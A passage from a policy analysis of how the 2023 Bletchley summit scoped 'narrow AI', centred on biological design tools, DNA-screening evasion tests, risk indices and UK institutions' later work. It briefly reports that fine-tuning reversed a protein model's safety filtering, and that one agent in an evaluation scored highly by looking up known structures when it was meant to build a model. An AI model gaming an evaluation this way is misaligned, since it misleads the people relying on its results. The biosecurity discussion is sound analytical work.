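Sceptics reply that a design is only a computer file, and that the difficult part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. There is some support for this in the case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons programme failed even though its lead scientist was a virologist with a PhD. Much of what a laboratory scientist knows is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Sandbrink accepted that this was an open question. He expected AI assistants to help with tacit knowledge that people can put into words, but much less with physical skills such as handling a pipette.

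The sceptics' position was still credible a year after the summit. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the published research, found that many studies were speculative or had weak or opaque methods. It concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk.

The evidence on language models is now better. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues at Active Site published a randomised trial in which novices carried out laboratory tasks, some with access to language models from mid-2025. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) counts it among the most rigorous studies of the question so far. The trial had 153 participants, according to Chan and colleagues, and access to the models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, although it brought modest gains at intermediate steps. In a second 2026 study, which used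 eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

AI was therefore much more helpful for computer work than for laboratory work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, similarly argues that AI agents still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and ambiguous physical results. However, Chan and colleagues also describe an analysis concluding that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated.

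These trials provide little evidence about narrow AI, because their participants were novices using language models. The sceptics' argument is strongest for novices and much weaker for a team with a good laboratory and years of experience. Sandbrink expected design tools to extend the abilities of such teams.

Laboratory work still slows experts down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI-generated designs often do not work as intended, so somebody has to test them to find the few that do. But better tools can lower this part of the barrier. If a tool needs ten attempts to produce a working protein where its predecessor needed a thousand, it removes a lot of laboratory work. The sceptics' reply therefore supports the view that design tools were not very dangerous in 2023, but gives little reason to expect that they never will be.

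### How many tools fit the example now

The best attempt to count hazardous biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the index found 1,107 AI-enabled tools from 76 countries. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), gives 1,131. The index then assessed in detail 57 state-of-the-art tools from eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design.

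RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", for high concern. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they deserve a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

The results often appear as percentages, which can make the numbers sound larger than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. Those percentages represent 13 Red tools, eight of them fully open source. The 57 tools were a selection of the most advanced, so the 23% figure can't be applied to all biological AI. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the full list, although nobody assessed most of the others in the same detail.

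This agrees surprisingly well with the government's guess in September 2023 that narrow AI would cause the relevant harms in only a few cases, through very specific systems. It also supports reading "specific narrow AI" in the declaration as particular systems, since most bioengineering tools would not qualify.

Most of the 57 systems probably came out after the summit or only shortly before it. According to Zakaria, the majority had come out within the 18 months before the research was done.

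A Red rating reflects what a tool can do, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. It does not mean that anyone has used the tool to cause harm. Several Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. This capability is dangerous, but it is also the reason to build the tools, because vaccine developers need the same predictions.

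Chan and colleagues report that the survey found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers were apparently no more careful with hazardous tools than with harmless ones. A separate study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11 of them.

### Genome-scale models

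Some newer models work with whole genomes. The best known is Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life and was described in *Nature* in March 2026. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made these phages in the laboratory, and 16 of them worked.

In 2023 Sandbrink expected design tools to move from simple proteins towards whole organisms, and this result is a step in that direction if a virus counts as an organism. It is still a long way from a weapon, since the phages do not infect people and the researchers based them on a small natural phage. Other work has found that Evo 2 produces viable phages only when they are close relatives of known ones, and that it reproduces the large-scale organisation of genomes poorly. Chan and colleagues found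 no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in a laboratory that it worked.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data to limit its ability to model them. Other researchers later restored part of that ability by training the model further, and the retrained model was modestly good at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder, but the developers cannot rely on it once others can retrain the model.

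The declaration's wording fits this case rather well, because Evo 2 may lack a harmful capability as released and still be a system that "could exhibit" one after someone modifies it.

Evo 2 is harder to place on the September diagram, because it is unclear whether it is narrow. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, and Evo 2 cannot do ordinary language tasks such as writing a letter. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some biological foundation models as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to many different scientific tasks within biology.

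The label would have affected whether Evo 2 was in scope in 2023. Under the diagram, a narrow model is in scope if it has a dangerous capability. If Evo 2 were classed as a general model, it would instead be compared with leading general models such as GPT-4. It would presumably be less capable than they are, and so out of scope as a sub-frontier foundation model. The government's example suggests that it would have wanted such a model in scope, so "narrow" is the more sensible label, even though Evo 2 can do many different tasks in its field.

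### Tests of DNA screening

Design tools can also weaken the screening of DNA orders. A scientist who needs a gene usually orders the DNA from a company, and software checks the order against known toxins and pathogens. The software has relied largely on sequence similarity, so a protein that does the same thing as a toxin but has a different sequence might pass.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry about this in autumn 2023, around the time of the summit, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He and his colleagues used AI to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then worked with DNA companies to test them on the screening software. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Even after the developers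 patched it, the software missed about 3% of the variants.

The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that design tools still struggle to produce proteins that both escape screening and work. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins.

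Even so, this is probably the best published evidence for the government's example. The problem came from specialised design tools and would exist even without chatbots. The remedy, better screening, catches a dangerous order whether the design came from a narrow tool, a general model or a human expert.

### General models that run the tools

Sandbrink had expected language models to make design tools easier to use, and by 2026 researchers could test how far this had happened. Lee and colleagues, at RAND, gave two kinds of test to AI agents based on seven language models. The first tested whether they could choose a suitable biological tool. Each of its 61 questions came in multiple-choice and open form, and each model answered all 122 prompts three times.

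Six of the seven models scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about what a tool does, with 53 tools to choose from. They did worse when the question described a biological goal that involved some risk. This was partly because the closed models (those whose developers control access) often refused to answer or content filters stopped them, but scores also fell on the questions that the models did answer.

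In the second test, the agents had ten attempts at each task using two tools that the Global Risk Index had identified as high priorities. Most of the agents that tried could do basic operations, but not reliably, and they often failed because of small mistakes in handling data. Lee and colleagues thought that a person checking the agent's work might catch many of these mistakes, even without already knowing the tool. They did not check whether any of the resulting protein designs would work.

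All seven models dated from February to April 2026, so these results may already understate what agents can do. In August Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude ran whole projects to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be useful in medicine. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, reported that 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) bound their target. Fourteen of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements had at least one working design. These hit rates were higher than those in Adaptyv's earlier design competitions for human experts.

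Anthropic's hypothesis was only that agents could supply much of the expertise and labour that a design project requires, which is the job of the person using the specialised tools. The study is therefore better evidence that a general model can replace the trained specialist than that it can replace the design software.

General models can also do some specialist work directly. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a benchmark in which they matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures. Their results were mixed where the task required biological creativity, and they could not automate the whole process.

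Sandbrink's division of the risks has become less clear-cut as a result. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum attributes both effects, wider access and a higher ceiling of harm, to general agents and biological tools working together. It also suggests that non-experts could use agents to assemble or adapt biological tools for narrow tasks, in which case a general model would be the source of the narrow one.

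### Whether narrow tools still need their own category

The line between narrow and general AI has faded considerably for users. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that people will soon send biological questions to an agent, which will call on a set of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. These users may not know or care which model did what. Testing only the agent or only the tools could miss what they can do together, so the government's 2023 argument about "narrow AI as tools for general AI" has much stronger evidence now than it did then.

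The distinction between general models and biological tools is still useful for making the systems safer. A few large companies develop the leading general models, whereas biological tools come from dozens of countries. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and open data. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that rules based on computing power may therefore fail to identify the dangerous ones. How well computing power predicts what these tools can do is an open question.

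Chan and colleagues argue that the techniques developers use to align general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. In RAND's tests, the obstacles to risky requests were the general models' refusals and the filters around them. Someone running an open-source design tool without an agent would encounter neither.

On balance, the bioengineering example supports a separate category for narrow systems, at least for deciding whose models governments should examine and which safeguards they should ask for. It gives much less support to assessing each system's danger in isolation, as in the diagram. The category could also lose much of its value. Sandbrink thought that language models might eventually become better at biological design than the specialised tools. If that happens, a policy for frontier AI would cover the most capable design systems, and the main reason to keep a separate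 policy for narrow systems would be the older tools people had already downloaded.

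## How the scope was received

Most critics of the summit's scope thought the agenda left out too many of AI's harms. Hardly any published criticism said that the government had chosen the wrong narrow AI systems or had failed to make clear which ones it meant.

The word "narrow" makes the two complaints easy to confuse. When Infosecurity Magazine reported criticism of the summit's "narrow focus", it meant a short list of topics, not specialised AI. The subjects also overlap, because many of the harms that critics wanted to add come from specialised programs, such as those that decide who gets a loan. But the critics objected to these programs as unfair, and the narrow-AI clause covered only systems with dangerous capabilities. Nearly all of these critics could therefore have been disappointed even if the government had explained the clause perfectly.

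### What critics wanted to add

Criticism began within hours of the introduction paper's release. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Allan Nixon, head of science and technology at the think tank Onward and a former adviser to the prime minister, was among those who thought the focus on misuse and loss of control was too narrow. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, suggested other priorities: misinformation (particularly in elections), deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and risks to creators of intellectual property.

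Stilgoe was harsher after the government published the programme in October. According to the blog Making Science Public, he called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary" and accused the government of letting the AI industry set the agenda. The blog also quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Nearly all of these systems are narrow AI, but the clause would not have covered them.

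The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, made a more practical argument. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director of law and policy, told Tech Monitor that there was considerable evidence of harm from existing systems, including deepfakes, disinformation, and discrimination in recruitment and public services. He thought measures such as testing before release could reduce hypothetical risks and protect people now. If so, the government did not have to choose between addressing present and future harms, at least where one test could detect both. This argument works well for bias that a developer could find in a hiring program before selling it, but less well for harms that depend on how an employer or a council later uses the program.

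Birtwistle also said that the government had narrowed the summit's remit "to focus solely on" frontier AI. That wasn't quite right, since the introduction paper included some narrow AI. The wider scope didn't address his objection, though, because a discriminatory recruitment program would still have been excluded.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced the letter for the campaign group Connected by Data, which had coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote about people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive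 policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a few large technology companies.

Amnesty International, Mozilla and several union federations signed. The largest federation represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, but that figure doesn't show how many of its members had a view on frontier AI.

The signatories objected to both the agenda and the guest list, and thought the two were connected because the companies that built frontier systems were the same ones "who now seek to shape the rules". The narrow-AI clause is slight evidence against the idea that industry simply dictated the scope, since the leading companies' definition of frontier models left out specialised systems and the government included some of them anyway. But the clause had so little effect on the programme that it hardly refutes the signatories.

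US Vice President Kamala Harris made the most prominent call for a wider agenda in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological weapons were profound threats. But she asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Defining AI safety was one of the speech's three planned goals, according to a White House background note reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023).

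Harris's definition was hardly broader than the one the UK government had given in September, but the two sides disagreed about who should address which dangers. The UK was content to leave bias and misinformation to other bodies while the summit dealt with misuse and loss of control, but Harris wanted leaders to address all of these dangers. The disagreement was limited, since the United States endorsed the declaration the same day.

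The healthcare algorithm and the facial recognition system are both narrow AI, so Harris was in effect asking for more attention to narrow systems than the UK had planned. Her reason was the harm these systems were already doing, and she did not mention the clause.

Other reactions had a similar emphasis. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* lists dozens of articles and statements from around the time of the summit, and notes that the earlier pieces tended to deal with excluded voices, the frontier focus and geopolitics. None of the headlines mentions narrow AI. This is weak evidence, because headlines don't show everything an article contains and Connected by Data had helped to organise the open letter. The digest does record a public discussion of AI in biotechnology at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London the week of the summit. The government's one example came from the same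 field.

### The case for concentrating on frontier AI

The government mainly replied that other international and national bodies were already working on the wider harms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also told Tech Monitor that frontier models would remain the focus because they posed severe risks and were developing fast.

The scope did leave some room for other subjects. In *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, an overview for the law firm Allen & Overy, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown note that the discussion paper dealt with bias and labour market disruption, and that Sunak's speech of 26 October called for the same discussions to address immediate harms. This may be why not everyone found the scope narrow. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) describes the risks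 as "cast quite widely", from artificial general intelligence that threatens human existence to deepfakes that reduce trust in information.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gave a fuller defence in *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. The paper starts from the way these models are made. A learning algorithm "grows" a neural network from a huge dataset, without developers writing the rules by hand, and the result is billions of numbers that even its makers cannot interpret. Making the models more powerful is nevertheless easy for anyone who can pay for the chips and data. AI companies raised $45 billion in private capital in the first nine months of 2023, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, expected his company to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones within 18 months. If developers do not know why a model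 behaves unexpectedly, they will struggle to fix it, and the danger will grow as models become more capable.

The point about money and scale is a good reason to prioritise general-purpose models, but the point about opacity can also apply to narrow AI, because a face-recognition program may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. One of the Centre for Future Generations' examples of dangerous unexpected behaviour is a self-driving car, which most people would call narrow. Its argument therefore supports concern about any opaque system powerful enough to do harm. That is closer to the government's scope, which included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, than to a meeting about frontier models alone. The think tank also did not want policymakers to neglect older kinds of AI.

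There was also a practical argument for focusing on frontier models. Only a few companies could build them, so the organisers could get most of those companies into one room. Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged in July that if millions of people could make frontier models, regulators might have to put more effort into controlling how people used them and protecting against dangerous uses. More people could already make biological design tools. This is a fair reason to leave those tools off the programme of a small meeting, but it also means the meeting could do little about them just by declaring them in scope.

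Stilgoe's charge that the risks were mostly imaginary has become hard to defend on misuse. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, concludes that misuse and crime involving frontier AI have already caused considerable harm. It is less definite about loss of control, which it lists among the catastrophic risks whose triggers are still poorly understood.

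Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who ran a research programme on AI risk at Cambridge, supported the summit but shared some of the critics' worries. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the consensus that future frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm, but warned that this focus "must not detract from" work on bias, privacy and other problems with systems already in use.

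Academics have continued to debate what counts as safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others, which is broadly the critics' view. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, have the opposite worry, that people have stretched "safety" well beyond its meaning in safety science to cover milder harms and harms of quite different kinds. Neither position settles what a two-day meeting should discuss. The UK's very broad definition of safety was consistent with its short agenda.

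### How readers understood the clause

A few law firms, journalists and research institutes described the scope in enough detail to compare their accounts with the official texts. These accounts are far too few to show how common any reading was.

Pinsent Masons quoted the declaration's full sentence on frontier AI, including the clause about narrow systems. The firm introduced the passage as a statement about the risks of frontier AI and did not comment on that clause.

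Computer Weekly reported that the governments had defined frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks. This paraphrase omits narrow AI, so it wrongly excludes a hazardous protein-design model. It also omits the comparison with today's most advanced models, so it would wrongly include a good chatbot that was noticeably less capable than those models.

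The Centre for Future Generations quoted only the opening words of the sentence, about risks at the frontier, and then gave its own definition of the frontier as the most advanced foundation models. It gave DALL·E 3 as an example, although the government had called that system narrow.

The lawyers Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown wrote that the UK government's discussion paper excluded narrow AI systems such as DALL·E 3 "from the summit scope". But the government had excluded these systems from the paper, not from the summit, and the paper's scope diagram included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. They may still be right that DALL·E 3 was out of scope, but if so, it was because an image generator is relatively low-risk, not because it is narrow.

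Bristows came closest to noticing that the government had departed from earlier definitions. The firm noted that the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, but not that the summit's scope covered some of them, and it treated the event as being about frontier AI alone. Yet Bristows quoted the definition of frontier AI from the government's introduction paper, and the sentence just before that definition, which the government had published five weeks earlier, mentions "specific narrow AI".

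The introduction paper, the diagram and the declaration all place some narrow AI within the summit's scope. Before the declaration, the government's definition of "frontier AI" covered only general-purpose models, so Bristows and Norton Rose Fulbright defined the term correctly. The mistake was to assume that a definition of frontier AI also defined the summit's scope. After governments endorsed the declaration, a definition that left out narrow AI also failed to cover everything they had agreed to call the frontier.

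The government's scope section was headed "what is Frontier AI?", which made this an easy mistake, though the practical effect was probably small. A company that made protein-design software might have concluded from one of these accounts that the declaration did not concern it. It would not have broken any law, but it could have missed the governments' view that some developers of narrow systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

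### Objections to the term "frontier AI"

Readers disagreed about which general-purpose models the term "frontier AI" covered. Tech Monitor took it to mean forthcoming models, such as GPT-5, that would be larger or more powerful than any then available. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research organisation, advised before the summit that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 qualified. But the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT as examples.

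The government had added to the confusion by using two definitions of frontier AI in the same month. In September it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Making Science Public, the announcement described frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". The introduction paper's definition does not require models to pose such a danger.

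Infosecurity Magazine reported in July 2023 that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised "frontier model" as an undefinable "moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. This was a fair criticism of the companies' definition. The government's later definition did cover the leading models of the day, although which models it covered would still change over time.

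Some critics also objected to where the term came from. Stilgoe and Infosecurity Magazine both said OpenAI had coined it. Making Science Public found it used simply to mean cutting-edge work in news reports from 2018, several of them about AI research in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out to Stilgoe that most of the July paper's authors were not from OpenAI. So OpenAI did not invent the phrase, although it and its competitors helped give it a meaning in policy.

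Others dislike the "frontier" metaphor. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) compares the pursuit of AI progress to the American western frontier, and warns that it can come to justify expansionism and excuse racial oppression. One of its examples is the dozens of Kenyans whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data. This is a serious criticism of how companies behave, but it has little bearing on which systems a government should examine for dangerous capabilities.

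Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*), called for people to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) summarises one objection of this kind, that frontier AI is "hype", a hypothetical thing that distracts people from AI's actual harms. It is now hard to maintain that frontier AI is hypothetical. The same white paper discusses how OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But the worry about distraction doesn't depend on whether the technology is real, and critics made essentially the same complaint about the summit's agenda.

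Defenders of the term "frontier AI" have mostly argued that it is useful. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term, with a definition very close to the UK's. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "very helpful" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not focus only on those models. This seems right, since the term works well enough as a name for the leading general models but causes trouble when people use it for everything that might be catastrophically dangerous.

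The term "frontier" made the narrow-AI clause easy to miss. It suggests a ranking, but the government included some narrow systems because they might be dangerous, however they ranked. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues that terms can strongly affect policy agendas and how well laws work, and describes "frontier AI models" as the concept that anchored the 2023 summit. Someone who looked up only that concept would have had no reason to think of narrow systems such as protein-design tools.

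An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, makes a more basic objection. It argues that models lead to harm only through their interaction with people, other technical systems and their surroundings, and that the safety risks of complex models have nothing to do with "capabilities". On this view, complex software becomes unsafe when nobody is able to sign off on its quality. If this is correct, it undermines the narrow-AI clause too, since the clause depends entirely on what a system could do. However, a drug-design model can find toxic molecules, which a chess program can't, and that is a good reason to examine the drug-design model more closely before anyone uses it, even though it hurts nobody until someone makes the molecules.

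### Later definitions

Palladium's magazine essay *Frontier Panic* describes how "frontier", a term for cutting-edge AI systems, became a formal category in 2023 because laboratories and governments thought some of these systems had dangerous capabilities. It traces the change through the July paper, the Frontier Model Forum and the renamed taskforce. This is accurate for the paper and the taskforce, but neither the Forum's definition nor the one the UK used for the summit mentioned danger.

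In November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras wrote that there was still "no single agreed definition" of frontier AI. They sort existing definitions into those based on capability relative to other models, capability combined with risk, the computing power used in training, or a mixture of these. For relative capability, they use the UK's wording from September 2023. None of their categories includes specialised systems, so they leave out the declaration's definition, which does.

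Ravindran and colleagues also take a much more favourable view of narrow AI, arguing that smaller and narrower systems are often easier to interpret and govern, and that the frontier could be the smallest model that can do the task. This is plausible for a program that helps farmers or translates public notices, but not for hazardous tools. A small model that designs toxins is harder to govern because it is easy to copy and needs little computing power to run.

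The closest recent counterpart to the declaration's clause is in the World Internet Conference's report, also from November 2026. The report's definition of frontier AI covers the most capable models "in general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as agents and robots that use them. Of the report's two leaders, Yi Zeng chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the comment on the declaration. But the report does not represent any individual's position, and nothing in the definition shows that it came from the summit.

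This definition resembles the reading of the declaration that compares a narrow system with the best of its kind but, unlike the declaration, it does not require the system to be potentially harmful. Taken literally, it would include the world's best Go program and exclude a mediocre program for finding toxic molecules. The declaration, on its most natural reading, would do the reverse.

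## What UK institutions did with the clause after the summit

At the summit, the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test AI systems, so it could apply the clause itself almost at once. AISI took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's research and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its remit has included hazardous narrow systems from the start, but it published almost nothing about specialised models for nearly three years.

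### The institute's remit

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) defined the AI Safety Institute's remit in the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The definition appears in a glossary entry for "advanced" and "frontier" AI, terms DSIT called contested. It covers highly capable general-purpose models, and also AI built for a single task "if the narrow system has high potential for harm". DSIT added that this matched the scope of the summit.

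The entry is clearer than the summit's own texts in three ways. It uses "narrow AI" to mean a specialised system, not a frontier model that someone uses for a particular job. Its test of "high potential for harm" is stricter than the declaration's "capabilities that cause harm". It also does not require a narrow system to match the most advanced models of any kind, which supports reading the declaration's comparison as applying only to general-purpose AI. The entry is good evidence of how the host government understood the scope, though DSIT may have been thinking of the September scope statement and not the declaration.

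It is less clear which harms count. DSIT defined AI safety to include psychological, social and economic harms, and the institute's early priorities included tests for bias and systemic discrimination. A program that wrongly stops thousands of people's benefits could therefore have "high potential for harm", although the summit had left such systems to others. DSIT seems not to have intended to include them, since it said the two scopes matched.

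Most of the document is about general-purpose models. DSIT wrote that the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, which the leading companies had promised to the taskforce. The planned tests for loss of control covered abilities such as deceiving human operators and self-replicating, which a protein-design tool doesn't have. The priority that best fits narrow AI is dual-use capabilities, including help with biological and chemical science. In its 2 November statement on safety testing, the UK government set the institute a first milestone of having its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due in 2024.

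### The February 2024 consultation response

DSIT had promised to work on clearer definitions before it responded to the consultation on its AI white paper. That response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), distinguishes three types of system:

- **Highly capable general-purpose AI** consists of foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models.
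- **Highly capable narrow AI** consists of foundation models that can do only a few kinds of task, usually in one field (biology, for example). Their capabilities must also "match or exceed those present in today's most advanced models". DSIT expected such models to be generally superhuman at these tasks.
- **AI agents** can complete long tasks with many steps, and can use tools, including narrow AI models.

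Narrow AI now had its own category, but DSIT had changed the test for inclusion from potential for harm in November to capability in February. The new test could therefore include a harmless model and exclude a dangerous but mediocre one. It was close to comparing each narrow system with the best in its field, though DSIT again did not specify which "most advanced models" it meant.

The requirement that a highly capable narrow system be a foundation model is also odd, because the same paper defines foundation models as adaptable to "a wide range of tasks". The two definitions are compatible if those tasks can all be in one field. A large protein model, for example, might be adaptable to dozens of tasks in biology and useless for anything else. But a small model trained for one task would then be outside the category, however dangerous it was. DSIT warned in the paper that someone could use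 a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds, and such a model need not be a foundation model.

DSIT thought that highly capable narrow systems might need "a different set of interventions" from general ones if they had potentially dangerous capabilities. It planned to keep gathering evidence on this, and thought it might one day give the developers of such systems new responsibilities. But its proposal for binding rules covered only the few companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose systems. It suggested identifying them by the computing power used in training and by tests of capability in risky areas.

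DSIT said it treated general-purpose developers differently mainly because their legal responsibilities were the least clear and because one flaw in a general model could cause harm in many sectors at once. A narrow system was more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit. This is persuasive for a program that reads medical scans, since health regulators already oversee medical devices. It is less persuasive for a protein-design model that a university gives away, and DSIT did not name a regulator for such models. Anderljung and colleagues had also wanted to leave dangerous narrow models to other laws, but thought it urgent to change those laws where they fell short.

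The Sunak government planned to give an update on the responsibilities of general-purpose AI developers by the end of 2024. It set no date for a decision on narrow systems, and it lost power that July.

The response also shows that the declaration had done little to change how the government defined frontier AI. Three months after 28 countries and the EU had included some narrow AI in their description of the frontier, DSIT said that its definition for the summit was the September one, which covers only general-purpose models. This fits the suspicion that narrow AI got into the declaration's definition through hasty drafting.

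### What the institute has tested

The institute's early published tests were of general-purpose models. In May 2024 AISI reported on the cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities of leading models, and later that year it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute wrote, "We primarily evaluate general-purpose Large Language Models". Testing a chatbot's knowledge of biology is useful, but it reveals little about what a specialised design tool can do.

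The institute's blog covers February 2024 to late October 2026, and nearly all of its posts about AI systems concern language models or agents built on them. One exception is AISI's February 2026 announcement of a partnership with the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Voice generators are arguably narrow AI, but the partnership was meant to explore the security and social implications of voice AI, and the announcement included no test results.

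The institute may have done more than it published. In its research agenda of May 2025, AISI said it could not reveal the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work was sensitive, and tests of hazardous biological tools are an obvious thing to keep secret. AISI also seems to have been interested in this area early on, since before its change of name it sought a specialist in machine learning for engineering biology and chemistry in a job advertisement titled *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*.

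Still, organisations outside the institute took the lead in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called on the institute to assess the risks of biological tools. The centre and RAND Europe also produced the most systematic published assessment so far, the Global Risk Index of 2025.

The gap probably arose because general models took up most of the institute's time. These models were improving quickly, companies kept releasing new ones, and the institute had been set up with a deadline for testing the next ones. Lack of access is a poor explanation. The institute is not a regulator and depends on companies to let it test unreleased models, but anyone can download an open-source protein-design tool.

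This changed in 2026, when AISI advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* to lead research into the "risk-relevant capabilities of specialised biological models" (closing date 6 September). The researcher would study models that predict the structure of biological molecules or design new ones, check whether good results on a computer lead to anything that works in a laboratory, and work on safeguards such as access controls and ways to limit what a model can do. The role is very close to what DSIT had promised in its 2023 definition.

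On 26 October the institute published posts on two studies that involve specialised models. The first, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tests narrow AI directly. Seven of its 12 authors work at the institute. The team trained protein models of several sizes, some on a full set of proteins and others on sets without viral ones, to see whether leaving out viral proteins makes a model less useful for work on viruses.

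Filtering the training data made the models worse on the excluded proteins, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. The effect was larger in bigger models, but further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost ability at little cost. Other researchers had already partly reversed the same safeguard in Evo 2, but nobody could tell how much ability the filtering had removed without an unfiltered copy for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues could measure this because they trained both filtered and unfiltered versions. They also noted that specialised models "remain understudied" in research on such safeguards.

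In the second study, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested general-purpose models on their ability to build narrow ones. They gave four coding agents the training data for a specialised tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that described it. Each agent then had 12 hours, one graphics chip and no internet access to build its own version. There were three tools to copy:

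- **A commercial tool for designing molecules**, whose code is secret. All four agents matched its score for producing valid molecules, or came within about 1% of it on average.
- **ProteinMPNN**, which proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 scored about 9% higher than the original on average, and the other three agents averaged between 77% and 92% of its score.
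- **RFdiffusion3**, a later version of a tool that the government had cited in 2023. No agent clearly reproduced it. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores, but only by looking up known protein structures when it should have built a model to generate new ones.

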